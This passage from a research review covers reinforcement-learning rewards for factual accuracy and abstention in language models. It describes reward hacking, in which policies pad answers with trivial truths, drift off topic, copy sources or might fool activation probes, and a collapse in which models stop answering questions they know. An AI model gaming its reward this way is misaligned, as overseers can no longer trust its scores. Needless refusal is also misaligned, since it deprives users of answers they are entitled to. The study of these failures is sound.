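The ratings used in evaluation have a similar problem. In one of the paper's examples, an answer that agreed to help break a government agency's encryption received 1 for factuality because it promoted illegal acts, while a partial refusal received 9. Some of the measured fall in hallucination may therefore reflect safer answers to harmful requests. The same model, GPT-4o-mini, also labelled the training data and rated the results, although its ratings on a sample correlated at 0.8 with human ratings.

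The gains were much smaller on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general prompts. F-DPO lowered the hallucination rate there in four models and raised it slightly in three. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. Most models had little room to improve because their rates were already below 5%. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions with one correct answer rose from 50.0% to 58.5%.

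### Adding verification agents

A binary label made before training cannot help with new answers, so *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) adds checking programs to the reward model itself. A language model first decides which checks a prompt needs. For factual prompts, a verification agent finds the points on which two answers differ, writes queries about them, gathers evidence and scores each answer. The final reward is a weighted sum of these scores and the score from an ordinary preference model.

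If two biographies of Marant agree that she studied in Leuven but give different birth years, the agent only needs to look up the year. This saves searches, but the agent will miss any error that both answers share. The weighted sum also means that a higher preference score can again offset lower accuracy, at a rate set by the weights.

### Reading the reward from a model's activations

Searches are expensive when every answer in a long training run has to be scored. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, first labelled claims written by Gemma 3 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. The probes then learned to predict Gemini's labels from Gemma's activations.

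One probe finds the claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is false. When a claim looks false, the policy receives a separate prompt to maintain, retract or correct it. Two further probes score retractions and corrections. Gemma also scores whether the response is readable and on topic, and the reward is the product of these scores. Because the scores are multiplied, good writing cannot make up for a probe score close to zero, as it could under the additive formula.

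The paper reports 58% fewer hallucinations, but training the policy accounts for only 10 percentage points. Another 35 points come from inserting retractions and corrections as the model writes, which makes the rest of the answer more accurate, and the repairs themselves account for the remaining 13. Reaching the full figure also requires the model to generate 32 possible repairs for each flagged claim and keep the best. On its own, the trained policy made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so its 10-point reduction did not come from making fewer claims.

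The method's clearest advantage is its low cost. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. The probes also ranked possible repairs better than Gemma's written grades did, so the activations contained information that those grades did not reflect.

A policy trained against a probe may learn to produce activations that the probe scores wrongly. Prasad and colleagues therefore ran the reward probes on the original Gemma's activations as it processed the policy's text, so changes inside the policy could not directly affect the score. The policy could still learn wording that produces misleading activations in the original model. The researchers found no sign of this, but they evaluated the policy with much the same Gemini prompts and tools that had produced the training labels,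 plus manual checks.

*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) applies a similar idea to systems of several language-model agents that answer from retrieved documents. Its critic estimates hallucination from the size of the outputs of attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier text. Keeping the critic fixed during training makes the reward stable but prevents the critic from adapting as the agents' behaviour changes.

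## How are long answers scored during reinforcement learning, and how do models exploit the score?

A flaw in a factuality score does more damage in online reinforcement learning than in DPO. With DPO, a policy can pick up only the shortcuts in the collected answers, whereas an online policy moves towards whatever scores well, including unforeseen habits. The checker also has to be fast enough to score answers during training.

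### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues describe their method as the first online one for long factual answers. If an answer makes $T$ claims and $F$ of them have support, its reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \ln(1+F) + \mu\, w$$

Here $w$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the base model (the model before any factuality training), and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format receives −1. The checker examines only the final answer, so false statements in the reasoning before it do not lower the score.

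The fraction is nearly the same as factual precision. The 1 added to the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also slightly favours longer answers. One true claim out of one scores 0.50, five out of five score 0.83, and fifty out of fifty score 0.98. The logarithm rewards detail with diminishing returns. Going from 5 to 10 supported claims adds $0.61\lambda$, while going from 30 to 35 adds only $0.15\lambda$.

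Suppose answer A makes five claims, all true, and answer B makes 40 claims, of which 30 are true. Without the relevance term, they score as follows:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| $F/(T+1)$ | 0.833 | 0.732 |
| $\ln(1+F)$ | 1.792 | 3.434 |
| Reward when $\lambda$ = 0.01 | 0.851 | 0.766 |
| Reward when $\lambda$ = 0.1 | 1.013 | 1.075 |

Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.062, the reward favours B despite its ten false claims.

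For their main model, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0 and $\mu$ to 0.1. If the judge preferred B, but not A, to the base model's answer, B would score 0.832 and A 0.833, so winning the comparison would almost exactly make up for the ten false claims. Training preserves these differences in score because the researchers used the variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

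The base model, Llama 3.1 8B, is also the judge. It generates its own answer to the question, then judges whether the policy's answer is better. This is a simple test of whether training has made the answers less helpful, but it relies on a small judge model.

### Making the checker fast enough

The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer because it does most of its steps one at a time. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues made it extract claims from all the sentences at once, run the web searches in parallel and then check all the claims together. This cut the average time to less than five seconds. The faster version used 32 Nvidia H100 chips to run eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the checker, compared with 40 chips for the training itself.

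The researchers had Llama 4 write 7,000 new questions for training, using examples from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, and LongFact, a set of questions that call for detailed factual answers. They had first tried to take factual questions directly from WildChat, but the language model they used to pick them out could not do so reliably.

The researchers used 3,000 of these questions to teach the model to reason before answering. The base model wrote ten answers to each question, and they trained it on the most precise one. Average precision on six benchmarks rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. They used the other 4,000 questions for reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote four answers to each.

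### What each term of the reward changed

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues then trained the model with different combinations of the three terms. The figures are averages over the six benchmarks, and the win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model to the base model.

| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
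| None (base model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The precision reward removed more than half of the unsupported claims and added supported ones, yet GPT-4o preferred the base model's answers more often than not. The detail term raised precision further, even though a model that adds detail usually makes more mistakes. The researchers found that the policy had added general statements that were true but had little to do with the question.

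In an extreme case from an early experiment, the model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few specific details about his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer had high precision and many supported claims, but gave the user almost no information about Wildes.

The relevance term largely solved this problem. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, it raised the win rate from 36.9% to 51.8% but lowered precision by 7.4 percentage points. Some of that lost precision probably mattered little, because it had come from the general statements. When $\lambda$ was raised to 0.1, the win rate fell below 50% again, so $\mu$ has to be large enough relative to $\lambda$.

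These results also help explain why the online model did better than the DPO model, which had similar precision (67.8%) but a win rate of only 37.8%. The DPO pairs were chosen without considering relevance. Online training on precision alone had a win rate of 43.5%, and adding the relevance term raised it by 10.9 points. Most of the 16.6-point gap therefore seems to come from the relevance term, and a smaller part from training online.

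Quality also fell under a precision reward with a different model and checker. At Baidu, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, used FActScore as the main online reward for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. FActScore rose from 48.7% to 57.6%, but on LongFact the trained model won only 29.6% of comparisons with the model it started from.

### How policies raise the score without correcting their errors

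A policy can exploit a factuality score in several ways, and each calls for a different countermeasure:

| Exploit | Why it raises the score | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Saying less | A short answer is easier to get entirely right | Reward the number of supported claims, or coverage of a checklist |
| Drifting off the question | The checker tests whether claims are true, not whether they are relevant | Have a judge compare the answer with the base model's |
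| Padding with trivial truths | Each one lowers the share of claims that are false | Merge repeated claims, give minor ones less weight, and ignore sentences that add nothing to the question |
| Copying from a supplied document | The document always supports its own sentences | Give credit for sentences that the model wrote itself |

The countermeasures can work against each other. Rewarding models for the number of supported claims discourages very short answers, but it also increases the incentive to pad answers and include irrelevant facts, as the ablation shows.

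Padding an answer with true claims improves any score that divides errors by claims. Suppose an answer about Ilse Marant makes ten claims, four of them false, so its error rate is 40%. If the policy adds ten trivial truths, for example that botany is the study of plants and that mosses are plants, the same four errors are spread over 20 claims and the error rate falls to 20%.

The padding raises the first term in Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' formula from 0.55 to 0.76. That gain of about 0.22 is more than twice the 0.1 that the answer would lose if the judge stopped preferring it. Deleting the four false claims would raise the term more, to 0.86, but the policy would have to identify them first, which it doesn't need to do to add trivial truths.

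*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found evidence of this problem in a rerun of FactGRPO, a reward that also combines factuality with relevance. The reward rose with the number of supported but irrelevant "filler" claims because the factuality term outweighed the relevance term. Fillers appeared in about two fifths of the long answers from every method that answered at length, so other rewards do not prevent them either.

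The same study shows that a factuality reward can stop measuring factuality altogether. KnowRL, another method it examined, looks up Wikipedia pages by title, but an open question has no title. The model also never produced the formatting tags that the reward expected. Only one of the reward's three terms was still informative on these questions.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) studies copying in long answers based on retrieved documents. A copied sentence is faithful to its source but may not answer the user's question. The paper cites earlier work on search engines that write answers, which found that more precise citations were correlated with more copying and with answers that users considered less useful. To remove trivially true sentences, the paper checks each sentence against the question alone. If a user asks about "the botanist Ilse Marant", for instance, a sentence saying she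 was a botanist should earn no credit.

### Weighted claims and a delayed penalty

Baichuan-M3 is a medical language model with 235 billion parameters. Its developers had trained the previous version mainly on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. As that version came to meet the common criteria, it added rarer clinical details to try to gain the remaining points, which increased the risk of hallucination. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes two ways a simple penalty for the share of false claims can fail. The model can dilute its errors with correct but unimportant statements, or it can become too cautious and write short answers.

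To counter dilution, the developers group claims with similar meanings and keep one from each group. They give each remaining claim $k$ a weight $w_k$ and calculate the penalty as

$$H = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, I_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $I_k$ is 1 if the checker finds claim $k$ refuted or uncertain, and 0 if it finds support. If the ten trivial truths in the Marant answer all repeat one point, grouping reduces them to a single claim. With equal weights, the penalty is then 4/11, or 36%, instead of 20%.

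The weights are meant to penalise errors in central claims more than errors in marginal ones, but they may do this less well than the developers intend, because $w_k$ is the claim's highest similarity to any sentence *in the answer*. If the answer contains the sentence "Botany is the study of plants", the claim matches it almost perfectly and gets a weight close to 1. Ten different trivial truths, each in its own sentence, could therefore still roughly halve the penalty. Weighting claims by their similarity to the question would address this more directly.

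To avoid excessive caution, the developers apply the penalty in full only to answers that already do well on the rubric. If $R_{\text{task}}$ is the rubric score, from 0 to 1, the total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - g\,H, \qquad g = \sigma\!\left(10 \cdot \frac{R_{\text{task}} - 0.85}{0.2}\right)$$

The gate $g$ is below 0.01 when the rubric score is 0.75, reaches 0.5 at 0.85, and exceeds 0.99 at 0.95. The policy can therefore learn to give good medical answers before hallucinations lower its reward much.

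The gate can also give a slightly worse answer a higher reward than a better one with the same errors. With a weighted error rate of 20%, an answer's total reward is 0.78 at a rubric score of 0.80 but only 0.72 at 0.90, because the penalty grows faster than the rubric score. This can happen only when $H$ is above 8%. Before factuality training, about 8% of the model's claims were refuted or uncertain on average, so the problem would mostly affect its less accurate answers.

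| | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without factuality training | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| With factuality training | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |

HealthBench is a set of medical conversations that graders score against rubrics. Factuality training nearly halved the rate of refuted claims and lowered the HealthBench score by 1.1 points. In a separate ablation, a fixed penalty reduced hallucinations by about as much but lowered the HealthBench score severely. The developers tested the grouping, weights and gate together, so the ablation does not show which of them protected the score.

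They also compared the model's claims with its apparent knowledge, which they probed separately. After training, 44.9% of the refuted claims matched the model's internal knowledge, a higher share than before. Training had mainly removed false claims that contradicted this knowledge, which suggests that it changed which claims the model made more than it changed the knowledge itself.

Speed again required compromises in the checker. The developers stored earlier verdicts and reused them for claims with the same or similar wording, which reduced external searches by about 85%. They acknowledge that the system can treat claims that differ slightly in a drug's dose as equivalent, a serious error in medicine. The small model that extracted claims during training also found only 73% of those that GPT-5 found in the same answers, and any false claim it misses goes unpenalised. For evaluation, the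 developers used GPT-5 as the extractor and ran a new search for each claim, which reduces both problems but keeps the same basic method.

Models can exploit rubrics too. The earlier rubrics depended only on the question, so the model learned to earn points with long answers and defensive stock phrases. A language model now checks high-scoring answers for hidden faults and drafts new criteria, which medical experts review. The developers add a criterion only if many answers violate it, and drop it once the violations stop.

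### When a small reward for detail fails

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* that answers get shorter when the incentive for detail is too weak. They trained Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B, an open model from Xiaomi. A long answer earned 1 point if the checker found support for every claim and 0 otherwise. A language model then subtracted points for low information density, taking off 0.2 if the answer was sufficient but gave no extra detail, 0.1 if it gave some, and nothing if it was comprehensive.

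This deduction is small compared with the risk of losing the whole point. In the earlier example, where each claim had a 2% chance of being false, a five-claim answer would have an expected reward of 0.70 even after the full deduction, compared with 0.36 for a comprehensive fifty-claim answer.

Both models made fewer claims after training. The figures for Qwen3-4B are:

| | Claims per answer, before | Claims per answer, after | Claims supported, before | Claims supported, after |
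|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | 8.5 | 4.5 | 83.6% | 92.6% |
| FActScore | 16.6 | 5.2 | 28.7% | 52.2% |
| LongFact | 22.6 | 11.2 | 89.9% | 96.2% |

These figures imply that, on LongFact, the model made nine or ten fewer supported claims per answer and about two fewer unsupported ones. That is a poor trade for most readers, though it might be worthwhile where a single error is dangerous.

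The share of FActScore answers without errors rose from 5% to 44%, but an answer that makes no claims counts as error-free. The trained Qwen models refused about 30% of the FActScore questions, so refusals probably account for much of the increase.

Wang and colleagues tried two other incentives for detail. One gave a bonus when a judge found the answer more informative than the original model's. It barely increased the number of claims, perhaps because the judge preferred the shorter, more accurate answers despite instructions to ignore accuracy. The other rewarded the policy for making as many claims as the original model. Answers became longer, but accuracy was the lowest of the three methods on all three benchmarks. This incentive counted false claims as well as true ones, so the result is weak evidence about rewards for *supported* claims, such as the logarithmic term of Chen, Kulikov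 and colleagues.

### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

A model that reasons before answering may also make false claims in its reasoning. Wang and colleagues compared checking the whole reasoning text, checking only the answer, and having the model write a short summary of its reasoning for the checker.

Checking the whole text improved results on FACTS Grounding, where the model answers from a supplied document, but worsened them on LongFact. The researchers suggest that the checker treated tentative ideas as final claims. If a model's reasoning first gives Marant's year of birth as 1871 and then corrects it to 1874, the penalty for "1871" discourages useful self-correction. Checking the full reasoning also means verifying much more text.

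Summaries took less work to check but gave mixed results. On FActScore, Qwen3-4B had 75.7% of its claims supported when the checker was given summaries and 52.2% when it was given only answers. MiMo-7B scored lower with summaries, at 27.2% compared with 32.7%. Wang and colleagues adopted the summaries as a compromise, but these results do not show a consistent benefit from scoring the reasoning.

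### Replacing web searches with the model's own knowledge

KLCF, a method from Li and colleagues, does the slow part of checking before training. The base model answers each training question, and a larger model checks the claims in those answers against Wikipedia. The supported claims become a checklist of about 11 facts for each question. Li and colleagues also train a small reward model on a mixture of supported and refuted claims to estimate whether a new claim is true.

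During reinforcement learning, the policy earns points for covering the checklist without contradicting it, and for making claims that the reward model considers likely to be true. No searches are necessary. Scoring an answer took an average of 2.0 seconds, compared with 10.9 seconds for a parallel version of VeriScore, which needed about 33 searches per answer. The difference in text processed was even larger, at about 1,500 input tokens compared with 334,000. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

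The two rewards pull in opposite directions. These are the results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Reward | FActScore | Recall on LongWiki | Win rate on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 46.8% | 0.66 | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 0.68 | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 0.37 | 36.8% |
| Both | 61.2% | 0.68 | 94.6% |

Recall on LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles, reaches 1 when an answer has 32 supported claims. With the truthfulness reward alone, the policy became accurate but left much out. The combination kept about two thirds of the FActScore improvement with no loss of recall. The high win rates are less impressive than they look because they come from comparisons with a base model that was not trained to follow instructions.

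The reward model classified 83% of claims correctly in a test with equal numbers of true and false claims, so it makes many more mistakes than a good checker that can consult documents. Its training data also left out claims that Wikipedia neither confirmed nor contradicted, which made up about a third of the base model's claims on the LongWiki-style questions. The reward model was therefore not trained on the obscure claims that are hardest to check, which are probably also the ones a model is most likely to invent. The evaluation would not fully reveal this weakness, because it relied mainly on the same checking model and on Wikipedia.

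### Assigning credit to individual claims

All the rewards above give one score to a whole answer, so they penalise true claims along with false ones in the same answer. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces each claim back to the words that express it and adjusts the training signal for those words. It applies this method to the reasoning that models write before answering short questions, with Wikipedia passages as evidence.

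The checker gives each claim a score $r$ between −1 (unsupported) and +1 (supported). To estimate how far to trust this score, the method removes the most relevant sentence from the evidence and runs the checker again. A large change in the score means the verdict probably depended on the evidence, while a small one means the checker may have relied on the wording of the claim. In a pilot test with human labels, three different checkers were more accurate when the score changed more.

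The method converts the change into a reliability weight $w$ between 0 and 1. If the whole response has advantage $A$, the words that express the claim receive

$$(1-w)\,A + w\,r\,|A|$$

Suppose a response has an advantage of +1, but its reasoning includes the false year 1871, which scores −0.9. If removing the key sentence changes the score by 0.9, $w$ is 0.98 and the words for the year receive about −0.85. Training then makes them less probable even though the response as a whole did well. If the score does not change, $w$ is 0.31 and the words receive +0.41, so training still reinforces the false year, but less strongly.

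Xie and colleagues tested FARCA on two 3-billion-parameter models. The Qwen model's average score on four hallucination benchmarks was 17.9 before training. Ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only the format and the final answer, raised it to 23.2, and FARCA raised it to 25.4. Removing either the link between claims and words or the reliability weights lowered FARCA's score to 24.4. About one point per component is a small gain for a method that needs GPT-4o to extract the claims from every response.

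The reliability weight may also be lowest for the claims that most need correcting. If a model invents a fact the evidence never mentions, the checker should find no support for it, whether or not a sentence is missing from the evidence. The score would hardly change, so the method would treat a correct verdict as unreliable. A true claim with one clear supporting sentence would have a high weight, so the method may be better at protecting true claims than at penalising invented ones.

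## How large must a penalty be before a model abstains instead of guessing?

The size of the penalty depends on how sure the model should be before it answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points. If the model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns an average of $p - \lambda(1-p)$ points. That is better than abstaining only when

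$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The threshold is 50% when $\lambda$ is 1, 75% when it is 3, and 90% when it is 9. Developers who want a model to answer only above confidence $t$ should set $\lambda$ to $t/(1-t)$. This is Chow's rule, from 1970. When $\lambda$ is zero, the threshold is also zero, which creates the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues found in benchmarks.

Suppose a model is 60% sure that Ilse Marant was born in 1874. Giving the year earns 0.2 points on average when $\lambda$ is 1 but loses 0.6 on average when $\lambda$ is 3. The same rule applies to each claim in a long answer. Kang and colleagues score claims in a way that is equivalent to a $\lambda$ of 1.5.

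Developers can also move the threshold by changing what abstention earns. If it earns $a$ points instead of 0, answering pays when

$$p > \frac{\lambda + a}{1+\lambda}$$

When $\lambda$ is 1, awarding half a point for abstaining raises the threshold from 50% to 75%, as tripling the penalty would. Deducting half a point instead lowers it to 25%.

These formulas describe the best policy under a given reward, but reinforcement learning may not find that policy. The model has to distinguish questions it can answer from questions it can't, and the training algorithm has to adjust the model's behaviour on each kind separately.

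### TruthRL's three-valued reward

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, use a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so the threshold is 50%. They train with GRPO, which gives these advantages to the answers in three possible groups of eight:

| Group | Each right answer | Each wrong answer | Each abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 wrong, 3 abstentions | – | −0.77 | +1.29 |
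| 2 right, 1 wrong, 5 abstentions | +1.46 | −1.88 | −0.21 |
| 8 abstentions | – | – | 0 |

Abstention has a positive advantage when wrong answers outnumber right ones within a group of attempts, and a negative one when the reverse is true. This is the 50% threshold applied to the group. The policy learns nothing from a group of eight abstentions, even if it could have answered correctly.

With a two-valued reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, the policy would learn nothing from the group with five wrong answers and three abstentions, because all eight would score −1. In the group with two right answers, the wrong answer and the abstentions would all have an advantage of −0.58, so training would discourage abstaining as much as answering wrongly.

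Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, then tested them on CRAG and three other benchmarks. The averages below are for tests without retrieved documents.

| Model and reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
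| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, two-valued reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The two-valued reward made both models more accurate but almost eliminated abstention. TruthRL greatly reduced wrong answers but lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point for Llama and 4 for Qwen. Before training, Llama was right on 38% of the questions it attempted and Qwen on 27%. After TruthRL, both were right on about 60%, so their attempts now scored higher on average than abstaining would have.

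The new abstentions also seem to have been on suitable questions. Wei and colleagues picked out CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, even with retrieved documents. The TruthRL version of Llama abstained on 84.5% of these and was wrong on the other 15.5%. The version trained with the two-valued reward was wrong on nearly all of them.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. These results are for Llama on CRAG, with retrieved documents:

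| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by only 1.1. Raising it again to 0.5 cut wrong answers by 3.6 points but right answers by 6.1. Wei and colleagues conclude that the neutral reward is best, but their measure gives right and wrong answers equal weight. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores higher.

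At that setting, the model was right on 76% of the questions it attempted, barely above the 75% threshold. That average would probably have been higher if the model had attempted only questions it had more than a 75% chance of getting right, so it was probably still answering some on which it should have abstained.

### When a harsher penalty stops the model answering

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested stronger penalties on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the training problems it attempted. At that accuracy, answering everything breaks even when $\lambda$ is 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. They trained the model for 100 steps with $\lambda$ set to 0.25, 0.8, 1.25 or 4 times this critical value.

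| Penalty, $\lambda$ | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Abstained after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | about 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | at least 99% (two runs) |

At the highest penalty, the model abstained even on the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Eight successes do not prove a success rate above 90%, but the model's rate was probably above that on many of these problems, and the best policy would have kept answering those.

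The penalty of 2.93 was above the critical value, yet the model continued to answer. Bottman and Oblomkov explain this by two competing effects of training. Abstention becomes more common as long as answering loses points on average, but the model also gets better at the problems it attempts. At 2.93, its accuracy on attempted training problems passed the 75% needed to break even within 40 steps, so answering began to gain points on average before the model had stopped doing it. At 9.38, accuracy reached only 80% in one run and 77% in the other, and the model stopped answering between steps 40 and 80.

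The penalty mostly determined whether the model answered at all, and the model did not apply the threshold separately to each problem. At a penalty of 2.93, it abstained on only 11% of the held-out problems that it had solved at most five times out of eight before training, although its success rate on many of these was probably below the 75% threshold. At the two lower penalties, it still answered most of the problems on which its earlier success rate was too low for answering to score better on average than abstaining.

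This was one small model on one kind of task, with one or two runs at each penalty. Bottman and Oblomkov do cite a similar pattern from Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), who found that too much abstention was temporary under one penalty but became universal under a harsher one.

### Why the KL penalty may not prevent this

If a model answered most questions before training, the KL penalty should in theory pull it back towards answering. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically why this pull can fail.

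They represent the decision to answer by a number $v$, which gives a probability of answering $P = \sigma(v)$. If $q$ is the chance that the answer is right, $v_0$ is the starting value of $v$, and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, training changes $v$ in proportion to

$$P(1-P)\,\big[\,(1+\lambda)q - \lambda - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\big]$$

The term $(1+\lambda)q - \lambda$ is the average score for answering, which is positive when $q$ is above the threshold. The term with $\beta$ pulls the model back towards the starting model. Both are multiplied by $P(1-P)$, which approaches zero as the model stops answering.

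Suppose the model starts with a 90% chance of answering. The pull from the KL penalty is $0.55\beta$ when that chance has fallen to 50%, but only $0.009\beta$ when it has fallen to 0.1%, even though the model is then much further from its starting point. The reward's push weakens in the same way, so almost nothing moves the model back towards answering.

This would do little harm if every question had its own $v$, because training would raise $v$ for questions above the threshold and lower it for the others. But when questions share part of the decision, training on questions the model gets wrong also makes it less likely to answer questions it knows.

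Suppose $\lambda$ is 3 and the model has a 95% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 20% chance on the other half. Answering earns an average of 0.8 points on the first half and loses 2.2 on the second, for an overall average of −0.7. If all the questions share one $v$, training lowers it until the model abstains on everything and scores 0. The best policy would answer only the first half and average 0.4 overall. Because the reward still rises from −0.7 to 0, a researcher watching it could mistake this outcome for success.

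In the class of models that Che and colleagues analysed, this collapse happens only when three conditions all hold: answering every question loses points on average, the questions share a limited internal measure that determines whether the model answers, and abstaining is a separate action available to the model.

They then looked for the collapse in real language models. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of factual questions it answered with high and low accuracy, chosen so that answering everything would lose points. The model had to use its first token to choose between answering and refusing, so they could directly read the probability that it would answer.

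On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer, the median probability of answering fell from nearly 100% to below 1% within ten training steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer the same questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge.

A control experiment supports their explanation. When they removed the reward signal from the low-accuracy questions and kept everything else the same, including the KL term, the median probability of answering the 500 questions stayed at 100%. Training on questions the model did not know had therefore caused it to stop answering questions it knew.

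A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed by step 10 and stayed that way for about 6,000 steps, then partly recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. By the end, the median probability of answering was back at 100%, but the mean was only 65%. Many training runs would end long before such a recovery.

### How GRPO can change the penalty

GRPO complicates this because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group of eight contains seven abstentions and one answer. The answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 point or 9. When answers are this rare, a penalty of 9 therefore acts like a penalty of 1, and the threshold for answering falls from 90% to 50%.

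Che and colleagues point out that this can reward the guesses the penalty was meant to prevent. With a 9-point penalty, the policy should abstain on a question it has a 70% chance of answering correctly, but when answers are rare, training pushes it to answer more often. When answers are common, the size of the penalty matters again and training pushes the policy back towards abstention. The share of attempts on such questions can therefore settle at a level that depends on the group size instead of the penalty the developers chose.

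This effect cannot explain the collapse in Bottman and Oblomkov's mathematics experiment, because they did not divide by the standard deviation. Che and colleagues also did not divide by it in the experiments where they trained the whole model.

### Why TruthRL did not collapse

Che and colleagues consider their argument consistent with TruthRL's results. TruthRL's penalty is already 1, so dividing by the standard deviation does not change its effective size. They also suggest that retrieved documents or selected training questions can make the model right so often that answering yields more reward on average than abstaining, in which case one of the conditions for collapse is not met.

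That explanation fits TruthRL's tests with retrieved documents better than those without. Before training, Llama without documents answered 40.1% of CRAG questions correctly and 44.5% incorrectly. Qwen did worse, at 30.6% and 48.1%. If the models did about as badly on the training questions, answering everything would have lost points at the start of training. But after TruthRL, Llama without documents attempted 55% of CRAG questions and answered most of them correctly.

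The models may have avoided collapse because their decisions to abstain were less closely linked across questions. Che and colleagues forced the choice at the first token and have not tested models that can refuse in their own words. Their proof also does not cover an ordinary language model, in which answers and refusals share the same parameters, although their experiments used such models. The milder penalty may have helped too, since a model has to be right on only half its attempts for answering to score at least as well as abstaining.

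The evidence so far supports a penalty of about 1 as a starting point for models of this size. It does not show that a penalty of 3 or 9 will always cause a collapse. Developers who use one that large should still monitor how often the model answers questions it is known to get right, because they can't detect a collapse from the average reward alone.

### Adjusting the reward to the question

One possible safeguard is to raise the penalty only after the model has improved. Bottman and Oblomkov tested a similar schedule on a logic task, in which the model could get a guaranteed reward by claiming that a statement followed from given rules, or try the harder task of showing that it did not. They first rewarded only work that a checker could verify, which made the model better at the task, and then introduced the guaranteed reward. In all three runs, the model continued to give the honest verdict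 on at least 67% of the relevant problems. When they offered the guaranteed reward from the start, that share fell to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering. They did not test the schedule on abstention, where it would mean starting with a small $\lambda$ and increasing it as accuracy rises.

Another approach raises the reward for abstaining on hard questions and lowers it on easy ones. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) estimate difficulty from the group of answers that GRPO already generates. They add $1 - 2\hat{p}$ to the advantage of each abstention, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempted answers that are right.

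In the group with five wrong answers and three abstentions, $\hat{p}$ is 0, so each abstention's advantage rises from +1.29 to +2.29. In the group with two right answers, one wrong answer and five abstentions, $\hat{p}$ is 2/3, so each abstention's advantage falls from −0.21 to −0.54.

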